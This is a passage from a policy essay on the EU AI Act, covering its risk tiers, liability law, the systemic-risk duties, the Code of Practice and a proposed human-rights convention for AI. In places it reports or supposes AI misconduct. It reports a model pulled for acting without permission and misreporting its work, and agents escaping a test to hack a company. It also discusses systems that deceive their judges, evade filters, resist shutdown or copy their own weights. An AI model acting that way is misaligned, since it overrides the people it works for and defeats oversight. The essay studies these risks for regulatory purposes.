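Ebers's other main complaint is that the tiers rest on little evidence. The Commission conceded that solid evidence of harm from AI was scarce. It relied heavily on public consultations, which used closed questions and suggested answers, and it never explained how it chose the areas in Annex III. Parliament and the Council then added further bans and high-risk uses with little justification. Ebers concludes that the tiers are a political compromise and largely arbitrary. For example, a tool that only finds duplicate entries in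 a dataset can fall under Annex III because of the sector it is used in, and its provider then has to show that it is harmless.

#### Harms to rights that nobody can measure

Grozdanovski and De Cooman reached a similar finding about the Commission's 2021 proposal, but they explain it differently. EU risk law usually deals with physical harm, so a regulator can estimate how many people a pesticide is likely to poison. The AI Act also deals with threats to rights such as privacy and dignity, which are hard to quantify. On their account, the Commission started from the EU's values and never made it a priority to base the law on evidence.

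This matters for the Act's legality because EU courts normally expect evidence on risk to be complete and objective. Grozdanovski and De Cooman doubt that the Commission's evidence would pass. They speculate that the Court of Justice may end up applying two standards. It would demand evidence for rules on health and the environment, but uphold rules on threats to rights if those rules are consistent with the EU's values and existing legislation.

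Rights are hard to measure, which is at least as much a problem for balancing as for the Act. A balancer has to put some figure on the harm of being refused a job because of a guess about one's religion. Without it, she cannot show whether the benefits of banning such guesses outweigh the burdens. Ebers's call for more weighing is hard to reconcile with his own argument that risk analysis suits rights poorly. He argues that an act either violates a right or doesn't, and that averaging over a society can hide an immense harm to one person.

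Missing evidence is also a problem for the negative-duty view, though a smaller one. Its defenders need some reason to think that a use of AI exposes people to serious risk, but they don't need to add up everyone's gains and losses.

Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, suggests that the legislature did weigh benefits, but earlier and more crudely. He argues that when a technology is young, the law tolerates some harm in return for later gains. He alludes to a thought experiment by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in which an evil deity offers a society some great convenience in exchange for a thousand young lives a year. Calabresi's students would refuse, and he would then ask them how the offer differed from the car. On Mantelero's reading, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, keeps data uses that pose a high risk to rights off the market, whereas the AI Act lets a provider sell a system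 whose risk is still high as long as it counts as "acceptable". If that is right, balancing describes the high-risk tier fairly well.

### Making companies pay for harm

A company that must compensate everyone it injures has a reason to be careful, so the legislature does not have to guess which precautions the company should take. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) made this case against a draft of the Act in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*.

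They objected that the Act treats AI like an ordinary product, starting from possible harms and working backward to precautions. This works for a lift, which can fail in a limited number of ways, but a general-purpose system has too many possible harms to list. The draft also required training data to be complete and free of errors, which nobody can check without already knowing the facts the data should record. The final Act asks for this only "to the best extent possible". They also distrusted human oversight, because people cannot read every output, checking a sample will tend to miss rare disasters, and the damage may be done by the time a person reacts.

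In place of the high-risk duties, Kretschmer and colleagues would require the developers and deployers of continuously updated systems to correct unlawful results quickly. Developers could not use contracts to pass this obligation down to their customers. Liability would depend on how often the system changes and on where the problem with its data comes from:

| Source of the problem | System deployed once | System continuously updated |
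|---|---|---|
| Circumstances that the parties do not control | Developer pays | Developer pays |
| Someone's strategic behaviour | Deployer pays | Both pay |

When a car park's gate reads number plates, the developer has to update the reader if the country changes the design of its plates. The car park's operator bears the loss if a driver gets in with a fake plate. With a chatbot that learns from its users, the developer and the operator are both responsible if people deliberately feed it biased material.

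Liability also gives victims a claim to compensation, which the Act mostly doesn't. The nurse whom a hiring tool ranked near the bottom can complain to an authority and, once the high-risk rules apply, ask the hospital to explain the tool's role in its decision. But any fine goes to public funds. If the company owes its duty to her, one would expect her to have a claim of her own.

#### What EU liability law now covers

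In 2022 the Commission proposed two directives to accompany the Act. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and prove that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims based on fault therefore still depend mostly on the law of each member state.

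The other proposal became the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data they did not use for work. A manufacturer can usually escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, which may well be true of a new kind of failure in an AI system.

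The directive also relies on safety regulation. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective. Someone injured by a badly tested medical AI system could therefore use a breach of the AI Act to help win her case. Replacing the high-risk duties with liability would remove this help.

The nurse would have to rely on discrimination law, because discrimination and a lost chance of a job do not by themselves give rise to a claim under the directive. Li's *Risk regulation and tort damage in the era of AI* identified this gap when both directives were still drafts. The Act regulates threats to fundamental rights, but people whose rights are violated often have no loss that a court will compensate. German law, for instance, limits compensation for some victims of hiring discrimination to three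 months' wages. Someone manipulated by a social media platform may never notice the loss of autonomy, and may get no compensation for it.

The history of steam power is not encouraging either. Mantelero recalls that explosions and fires were common in its early years, when strict liability would have protected victims best. Legislators and courts introduced stricter rules only after safety measures had become easier and cheaper.

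#### Harms too large to pay for

Suppose a company with assets of €2 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing €100 billion of damage. The expected damage is €100 million, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected liability is €2 million. A safeguard that costs €10 million and halves the risk would reduce the expected damage by €50 million. It would reduce the company's expected liability by only €1 million, so a company that looked only at its liability would not buy it.

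Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount insurers are willing to cover. Courts could also award extra damages after small accidents that reveal a much larger danger, but this works only if a small accident comes first. Neither measure helps much with the worst cases. The relatives of people killed by an engineered pathogen could sue, but no payment would restore the dead, and a company that had caused millions of deaths could not pay the damages. After human extinction there would be no claimant and no court. If people permanently lost control of the systems running their governments, they might survive but be unable to enforce a judgment.

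Kretschmer and colleagues partly concede this. They accept that a society may prohibit some AI systems in advance and may judge the risks of others unacceptable, as with nuclear technology. Their proposal is therefore an alternative to the Act for hiring tools and chatbots much more than for long-run risks.

### Which of these views conflict

A company's duty not to harm and a state's duty to protect are compatible, because the state can fulfil its own duty by enforcing the company's. Liability is also compatible with both, as long as it supplements rules made in advance. A company that breaks its duty to someone can owe that person compensation as well as a fine. The disagreement is over whether paying compensation afterwards makes it permissible to impose the risk.

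Balancing can also be compatible with a duty not to harm if it operates only within the limits set by that duty, for instance when a legislature uses it to choose the cheapest way to enforce the duty. Pure balancing has no such limits, so it permits harms that the duty forbids.

Suppose a housing charity runs a budgeting app whose AI deceives ten tenants into handing over their rent money, and all ten lose their homes. Because the charity has negotiated discounts with landlords, it can use the money to prevent eleven equally bad evictions elsewhere. On a pure balancing view, the scheme is justified if nothing else counts, because one fewer tenant loses their home. The constraint against doing harm forbids it, since the charity may not make ten tenants homeless to keep eleven others housed.

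A balancer would reply that other effects also count, such as the fear and distrust that would spread once people learned of the scheme. That is probably true, but it makes the wrong done to the ten tenants depend on whether anyone finds out. Article 5 bans manipulation that causes significant harm whether or not anyone finds out, and Li says the bans apply "whatever their usefulness".

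## The view that the tier for the most capable models covers long-run risks

People who think the AI Act already covers long-run risks point to Articles 51 to 55, which govern general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk. They argue that these articles identify the models most likely to cause a catastrophe and require their providers to look for dangers and reduce them, and that the Commission can intervene if the providers don't.

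Article 3 defines systemic risk broadly enough to support this view. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread at scale through the products that use them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". A pandemic that a model helped start would qualify, as would a lasting loss of human control.

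The definition has no time limit, so a harm thirty years away counts if it is reasonably foreseeable now. It doesn't mention future generations, but preventing extinction protects them too. Leaving them out matters mainly when someone has to decide what chance of extinction is acceptable.

### How a model enters the tier

A model belongs in the tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the technology improves. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria such as its size, benchmark results and number of users.

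Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also uses its presumption about computing power. The threshold is still 10²⁵ operations in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Engineers often estimate the operations needed to train a language model as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the AI Office treats a model as general-purpose from 10²³ operations if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The presumption of systemic risk therefore starts at a hundred times that amount.

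Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, but a company can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. The presumption also puts the burden of proof on the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can submit arguments with the notification that its model is an exception. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that these arguments must be based on what the model can do. If they are too weak to settle the question, the model stays in the tier, which is a sensible rule for risks that nobody can measure well.

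### What Article 55 requires

Providers of these models have four duties on top of those that apply to every general-purpose model:

- **Evaluation.** They must test the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously.
- **Assessment and mitigation.** They must assess possible systemic risks in the EU and mitigate them.
- **Incident reporting.** They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
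- **Cybersecurity.** They must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The last duty matters for long-run risks because thieves who copied a model's weights could remove its safeguards, and a later order to the company would not recover the copy.

The second duty covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, as well as from its release and use. If it covered only release and use, Article 55 would not require the provider to prepare for a disaster that the model could cause before anyone sells it, for example by escaping its developer's control during testing.

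Other parts of the Act, however, suggest that it does not cover models before release. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out prototypes. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. One way to reconcile these provisions is to read the Act as making a company that releases a model in the EU also answer for the risks it took while building it. The early notification rule supports this reading, because it would make little sense if the Act ignored everything before release. But the Act would still not cover a company that never places its model on the EU market.

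A company's own use of a model can also count as placing it on the market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this happens when a provider builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

### The Code of Practice

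Article 55 doesn't explain how to assess a risk such as loss of control. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does, in far more detail than the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the chapter as independent experts at the Commission's invitation.

The Code is voluntary, and providers have the same legal duty whether or not they sign it. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. However, following it is not conclusive proof. A provider that doesn't sign must use other adequate means to show that it complies.

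*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 28 organisations as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta and DeepSeek are not listed.

#### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Each signatory writes a framework that explains how it will manage systemic risk. It then takes each model through a cycle:

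1. Identify the systemic risks and write scenarios of how each could cause harm.
2. Analyse each risk by testing the model, gathering other evidence and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again from step 1.

Signatories must always consider the same four dangers that the Commission gives as examples of systemic risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The list therefore comes close to naming two of the three kinds of long-run risk, mass death and lasting loss of human control.

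To decide what is acceptable, a signatory defines "risk tiers" for each of these four risks. Each company sets its own tiers, unlike those in the Act, and bases them mainly on what a model can do. For biological weapons, the first tier might cover models that help a trained biologist work faster, and the second might cover models that let a novice do what only a trained biologist could do before. The company must say in advance what safeguards each tier requires. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached, so that the company thinks about the next danger before it arrives.

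In its framework, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, and calls for companies to extrapolate from current trends. These provisions are the best evidence that the Code covers more than the models already on sale.

Under the Code, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first make them acceptable, and if necessary hold back, restrict or withdraw the model.

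#### Deadlines

A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. After release, it must reassess the framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works.

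The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are shorter and run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights to an outside system), ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

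### One model from planning to release

Suppose a Californian company plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Training would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, nine times the threshold. The company has signed the Code and wants to release the model in Europe on 1 September 2027.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The company commits to the training run | Notify the Commission within two weeks (Article 52) |
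| 15 February | It sends the notification | Confirm the framework by 15 March and give the AI Office a copy within five business days (Code) |
| 1 March to 29 May | It trains the model, passing the threshold on the tenth day | Run quick tests at planned points (Code) and protect the model against theft (Article 55) |
| June and July | It tests the finished model | Evaluate the model and assess its systemic risks (Article 55), including the four named risks (Code) |
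| August | It prepares the release | Mitigate the risks (Article 55), assess them again and report the results to the AI Office (Code) |
| By 1 September | It completes the paperwork | Appoint a representative in the EU (Article 54); finish the documentation, copyright policy and training summary (Article 53) |
| After 1 September | People use the model | Monitor it, report serious incidents and keep reducing the risks (Article 55 and Code) |

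According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the representative must check that the company has drawn up its documentation and met its duties. The representative must resign and tell the AI Office why if it has reason to think the company is breaking the rules.

In June, the testers might find that the model could help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen, and they might get past its filters in two days. The company's framework permits release at this tier only if filters reliably block such requests, so the company must improve the filters and repeat the cycle. If the new filters hold, the company may decide that the risk is acceptable and release the model on schedule, and no official has to approve that decision.

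### How the rules can change without a new statute

A law that couldn't be updated would be little use against new dangers, so the Act lets the Commission amend some parts of it through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission makes under powers the statute gives it. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the computing threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also add benchmarks, change the criteria for designating models, and add high-risk uses to Annex III within the areas already listed there.

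The procedure is fairly quick. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission's power to adopt such acts lasts until August 2029, then renews automatically for five years at a time unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

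The Commission can use delegated acts to change which models are in the top tier, but not to ban anything new under Article 5 or to add to the duties in Article 55. A duty to obtain a licence before training would therefore need new legislation, as the two bans of 2026 did. The Code is easier to revise and already requires signatories to keep up with the state of the art, but a revised Code would still be voluntary.

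The Commission must also consider every year whether the lists of bans and high-risk uses need amending, and report its findings to Parliament and the Council. It must evaluate the AI Office's powers by August 2028 and the whole Act by August 2029. These reviews can lead to a proposal to amend the Act, but they don't change the law by themselves.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can act faster. It may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model belongs in the top tier or poses a "concrete identifiable risk" in the EU. The alert must give facts and reasons. Test results showing that a model tried to avoid being shut down would probably be enough, while a general argument that future models may become uncontrollable probably would not. The Commission can then choose whether to investigate.

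### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission can now demand documents and information, and test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can require the provider to mitigate a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about it. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes technical dialogue with providers as its "first tool of choice" and the formal powers as a fallback.

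The AI Office began using its formal powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. It also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the only people outside management to know that a company has ignored a bad test result.

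The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, but it would be €1.4 billion if the same company sold a social scoring system. This is a problem for the claim that the tiers track how strict each duty is, because carelessly risking a pandemic seems worse than unfair scoring. One can reply that the careless company may also lose the right to sell its model in the EU, which could cost it far more than the fine.

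### Who decides, and what happens if they are wrong

The provider is the first to decide that a risk is acceptable, using criteria it chose. Its framework must describe whether governments and other outsiders influence the choice to proceed and, if so, how. A company could therefore answer that they don't. By contrast, a drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the EU until a public authority has approved it.

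In 2024, before the Code existed, the Centre for Future Generations objected that the rules would depend entirely on companies reporting on themselves. It thought this was enough for the models of that time but not for later ones that might help create pandemics, and it called for compulsory outside evaluation before both development and release. The Code partly meets this objection, because signatories must normally also have independent evaluators test the model. They may skip this if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if they search properly and find nobody qualified. When independent evaluators are used, they supply evidence, but the company still makes the decision.

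The AI Office can disagree with the company. It sees the unredacted framework and test results and can order a recall, so a company with absurd criteria would have to defend them to the Office. This is a real check, but a company can release its model before the AI Office has finished reading the documents.

Judging each model separately also hides how risks add up. If companies considered a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe acceptable for each model and released fifty such models a year, they would release 1,000 in twenty years. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, even though each company could honestly say that its own model was safe enough. The AI Office is better placed than any one company to see the total risk, but the Act doesn't set a limit on it.

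If a provider misjudges an ordinary risk, the system corrects the mistake reasonably well. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice and someone is badly hurt. The provider reports it, fixes the model and may pay a fine, and later users are safer. This works because the first accident is small compared with all the accidents that might follow. But an engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone filed a report, and after a loss of control, an order to withdraw the model might be impossible to carry out. For these risks, nearly all the protection has to come from the provider's decision before release.

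A provider that followed the best available methods and was still wrong might not have broken the law. That is fair to the provider, since nobody can owe more than reasonable care about something unknowable, but it means that a catastrophe could happen even if providers fully complied with Article 55.

#### Whether this amounts to a duty not to build

A signatory of the Code would have to stop developing a model if no available safeguard could make its risks acceptable. The Code therefore contains a duty not to build, but the duty applies only if the company itself finds the risks unacceptable. The company can also revise its own risk tiers, though it must explain the change and show the AI Office the new version.

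Without the Code, the duty is weaker. Article 55 requires providers only to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, and has no counterpart to Article 9's standard of acceptable residual risk. A provider that hasn't signed the Code could argue that reducing a risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 counts as mitigation, and that the Act requires nothing more. The Commission would surely disagree, and a court might well side with it, because leaving a risk that high hardly serves the Act's aim of a high level of protection.

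The Commission's powers include restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model, all of which presuppose that the model is on the market or about to be. Nothing in Articles 51 to 55 states that halting a training run is a "mitigation measure". The Commission could perhaps argue that it is, but a company ordered to stop training would have good grounds to challenge the order in court.

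## The view that lists of known dangers fall short and a general duty is needed

The Act does not mention a power to halt a training run, so it is unclear whether the Commission could do so. Some critics think gaps like this are unavoidable, because a law that sorts known uses can forbid only what its drafters foresaw, and advanced AI may do harm in ways that nobody foresaw.

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes backing the specific rules with a general duty for AI systems not to violate people's negative rights. Bajgar is an AI researcher and Horenovsky is a legal scholar. They made the legal argument more briefly in *Narrow Rules are not Enough* (Verfassungsblog, 2022).

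### Why lists leave gaps

Legislators may act too late if they wait until they have seen a harm, because the harms from AI could become larger and arrive faster. But writing specific rules earlier means describing future harms in detail, and people can't see that far ahead. A general duty partly avoids this problem because its drafters only need to know what must not happen to people, not how it might happen.

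Critics can point to the Act itself as an example, since its drafters had to add the rules on general-purpose models after systems such as ChatGPT didn't fit the original tiers.

AI also poses a difficulty that lifts and pesticides don't. An AI system searches for ways to achieve its goal, and it may find one that follows its instructions but defeats their purpose. Suppose a bank tells a trading system to maximise profit and forbids twelve known forms of market manipulation. If a thirteenth form is profitable, the system will tend to find it, and if the bank then forbids that one, the system will tend to move on to a fourteenth. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem.

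But the Act also covers some dangers it does not list. Its definition of systemic risk is open-ended, and Article 9 covers unlisted hazards if they are reasonably foreseeable. Article 82 lets a national authority act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers people. The criticism therefore applies mostly to Article 5 and Annex III. If a system outside those lists caused a new kind of harm, and no model in the top tier was involved, few of the Act's provisions would apply.

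### Negative rights as the general duty

Negative rights correspond to negative duties, so one person's right not to be robbed matches everyone else's duty not to rob her. Bajgar and Horenovsky leave out positive rights partly because the state is the natural provider of services such as health care and pensions, and there is no reason for a warehouse robot to supply them. Governments also disagree more about economic and social rights. But many positive rights also imply negative duties. The right to health care, for example, means that the robot must not block an ambulance.

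Some AI safety researchers would go further and teach AI systems the whole of human values. A binding rule would have to specify whose values count, and the Verfassungsblog essay treats worldwide agreement on that as unrealistic for the foreseeable future. Agreement on a few basic protections is easier, because nearly every country already punishes killing, injury and theft, though for different religious, ethical or political reasons. The two authors expect even authoritarian governments to agree, since none of them wants machines attacking people in its streets. Their proposal depends on governments continuing to agree once they negotiate the details, rather than on the constraint against doing harm, because they make no moral argument for human rights. They admit that negotiators might weaken the protections.

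Someone has to interpret abstract rights. On this proposal, an AI system's behaviour complies with human rights if a designated system of courts or commissions would judge that it does. The judges would ask which rights are relevant, whether the behaviour interferes with them, and whether the law permits the interference. For example, a delivery robot that films people through their windows interferes with their privacy, so its owner would need a legal ground for the filming.

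Judges could hear only a tiny share of cases, so developers would train AI systems to predict how a judge would rule on an action before taking it. The training material could include statutes, direct feedback from people, and court judgments, of which the European Court of Human Rights alone has issued more than 60,000. A system that could not tell whether its plan was permissible would choose a safer plan or ask a human.

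#### Rights as constraints on a goal

A cleaning robot could keep a house spotless by stopping anyone from entering it. Rights are meant to limit how the robot pursues its goal, so that no amount of cleanliness can justify locking people out.

Suppose a system earns a numerical reward for its task, up to a maximum of R, and its designers want it to reject any plan that has a probability of p or more of violating a right. They can set the penalty for a violation at

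penalty = R / p.

When the probability of a violation is p, the expected penalty is p × R / p = R, which cancels the largest reward the system could earn. With R = 100 and p = 1 in 1,000, the penalty is 100,000. A plan with a 1-in-500 chance of a violation has an expected penalty of 200, so the system rejects it whatever the task is worth. A plan with a 1-in-10,000 chance has an expected penalty of 10, so the system may go ahead if the plan earns enough. Rights therefore act as a constraint only when the probability of a violation is above p, and below that the system weighs the expected penalty against the reward.

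The method fails if the reward has no maximum, because a large enough reward outweighs any finite penalty. Bajgar and Horenovsky also want developers to train the system on the reward and the penalty together. If a separate filter blocked some of its plans, the system would have an incentive to trick the filter.

#### The convention

An international convention would list the protected rights, almost certainly including life, security of the person, property and freedom from torture. The United Nations could oversee it, or a smaller group of countries could start it and let others join. National courts would enforce it against companies. An international agency could monitor AI systems, settle disputes between states and rule on whether a country had done enough to prevent violations. The convention would not cover military systems.

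Under the approach described in Verfassungsblog's essay, producers of autonomous AI systems would have a direct legal duty to prevent violations of the listed rights, and would be liable if they failed. Specific rules would still govern familiar situations, and the general duty would apply where those rules did not. If someone could use a sufficiently powerful system to violate another person's rights, the producer would have to build in a safeguard or, where that was impractical, warn the user, who would then be responsible.

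### The same duty on both sides

People who defend the AI Act's tiers as a way to enforce a duty not to harm have a reason to accept this proposal. If the duty explains why a company may not sell manipulative software, it also applies to a company that finds a harmful use the Act doesn't mention, so the tiers probably don't cover everything the duty forbids.

A defender of the tiers can reply that a state may enforce only part of a duty, and has a good reason to do so here. Companies should be able to find out in advance what the law forbids, especially when the fines are so high. They can learn this from a list, but would have to guess what a duty to respect human rights forbids.

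EU law already combines specific rules with a general duty for consumer products. The General Product Safety Regulation requires businesses to sell only safe products, whether or not a specific rule covers the danger, and the AI Act's recitals describe it as a safety net. But it protects only consumers' health and safety, so it doesn't help a job applicant, and it doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally. Bajgar and Horenovsky's duty would cover far more, so its weaknesses are more serious.

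### Where a general duty could fail

The authors answer the objection that rights are too vague by arguing that courts already turn abstract rights into definite rulings. This is convincing for killing and theft, but less so for conflicts between privacy and free speech, where courts weigh the circumstances of each case. Most past cases also involve people, companies or governments as defendants, rather than AI systems. The proposal lets countries interpret rights somewhat differently, so an AI system could avoid violations by refusing to do anything that might count as one in any country. If one country treated mocking an official as a violation of his dignity, a chatbot might stop writing satire in every country.

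A court ruling that comes after a pandemic does little good. The proposal therefore has the AI system predict the ruling beforehand, so most of the protection depends on the system predicting correctly and then obeying its own prediction. The published evidence that a system can predict correctly was slight. GPT-3, an early language model, was given a plan to steer users towards conspiracy videos because believers are easier to predict, and it answered that the plan violated freedom of thought. This was offered only as an illustration. Models have improved greatly since then, but a system that can recognise a violation may still commit one. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model partly because it continued tasks without asking permission and was not always honest about what it had done.

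**Systems that influence the judge.** If compliance means doing whatever the commissioners would accept, a capable system can comply by changing their minds. It might mislead them about what it did, or gradually shift public opinion until they approved of it. Bajgar and Horenovsky call this one of the main open challenges, and one that other approaches to AI safety also face. They suggest cancelling some plans at random and having a later, better-equipped commission judge their descriptions, since a plan that nobody carried out cannot have influenced the commissioners. They would also give commissioners AI assistants and let them revise old rulings when deception comes to light. The threat of revision deters a system only while people still control the commission, so it would be weakest against a lasting loss of human control.

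**Finite penalties for irreversible harm.** An infinite penalty would paralyse a system, because almost every action has some tiny chance of leading to a death. Designers can make a finite penalty as strict as they like. To make the system in the earlier example reject any plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing human extinction, they would set the penalty at 100 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 10¹¹. But the system's estimates must then be accurate at that scale. If it estimates the chance at one in ten billion when the true figure is one in a million, it calculates an expected penalty of 10 instead of 100,000, and may go ahead. Without formal guarantees that limit such errors, the probability estimate matters more than the size of the penalty. The paper calls for such guarantees, but doubts whether one leading method, Bayesian statistics, will work for large systems.

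**Harms that violate no listed right.** The convention would itself contain a list, but a list of what people must be protected from is shorter than a list of products and goes out of date more slowly. Its proponents would add rights as agreement grows, such as a right not to be lied to by AI systems, and they leave room for the rights of future generations. They concede that the convention gives only limited protection against structural risks, which arise from many systems acting together. Suppose that over thirty years every ministry, bank and army lawfully hands its decisions to AI systems, each time for good reasons, until nobody can take the decisions back. People would have lost control even though no single handover violated anyone's right to life or property. The duty therefore deals much better with mass killing than with gradual loss of control.

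### What companies might have to do before any harm occurs

Several proposals from 2026 put demands on developers before a model can do damage. They differ most in what happens when no outsider objects:

| Remedy | Demand on the developer | If no outsider objects |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Let outsiders inspect the company and its models | Work continues |
| Safety case | Show that the next step is acceptably safe | Work continues once the company's own reviewers agree |
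| Permission | Satisfy a public authority | Work waits until the authority agrees |
| Agreed pace | Keep to a shared limit | Depends on the agreement |

#### Audits

The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require audits of AI developers according to their revenue and resources. A new official in the Commerce Department could license independent organisations to assess companies' practices, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft federal bill with a similar requirement. Outside evaluators would regularly review each large developer and report any imminent risk of a listed kind to the government within 72 hours, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

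An audit produces information and doesn't by itself make anything safer. It enforces a duty not to harm indirectly, as the AI Act's register does, by helping someone else notice a breach. How well this works depends on what the auditor checks. If the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own safety plan, a company that follows a careless plan will pass.

#### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 apply it to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. The company would write the safety case before a frontier training run, and several senior managers would review it. According to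 *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, each of them could veto the run, and the executives in charge would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines don't cover deployment and that OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". But by November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

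Safety cases partly answer the argument against lists. The developer has to argue that no unacceptable danger remains, instead of the regulator having to name each danger, and a reviewer can challenge that argument by raising a danger nobody has named before. But the developer can still overlook a danger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then concluded that isolating its models is not enough on its own, though it still relies heavily on isolation during training. Before that incident, a safety case that rested on isolation alone might well have persuaded its reviewers.

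Of the four remedies, requiring a safety case comes closest to enforcing a duty not to harm. Someone who stores poison above a village's well owes the villagers good reason to think the barrels will hold, and in a safety case a developer gives that kind of reason in writing. OpenAI, however, both writes and judges its own safety case, and no law entitles the people at risk to see it.

#### Permission

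A true permission rule forbids training or release until an authority agrees. Most of the American proposals instead give the government a veto, so the work goes ahead unless an official stops it. Under the Frontier Act, the commerce secretary could suspend development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The test in Anthropic's draft bill is harder to meet. Baker Botts reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed a foreseeable risk of severe harm in the near future. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in losses or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Because the bill lists only these three sources of risk, the government could not use this power against a model that was dangerous in another way.

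Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed broader rules on 30 November 2026. The news site Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that they include risk assessments before training, government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. The Greek trade publication InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed all the rules. This resembles Bajgar and Horenovsky's design, in which a general duty backs up the specific ones.

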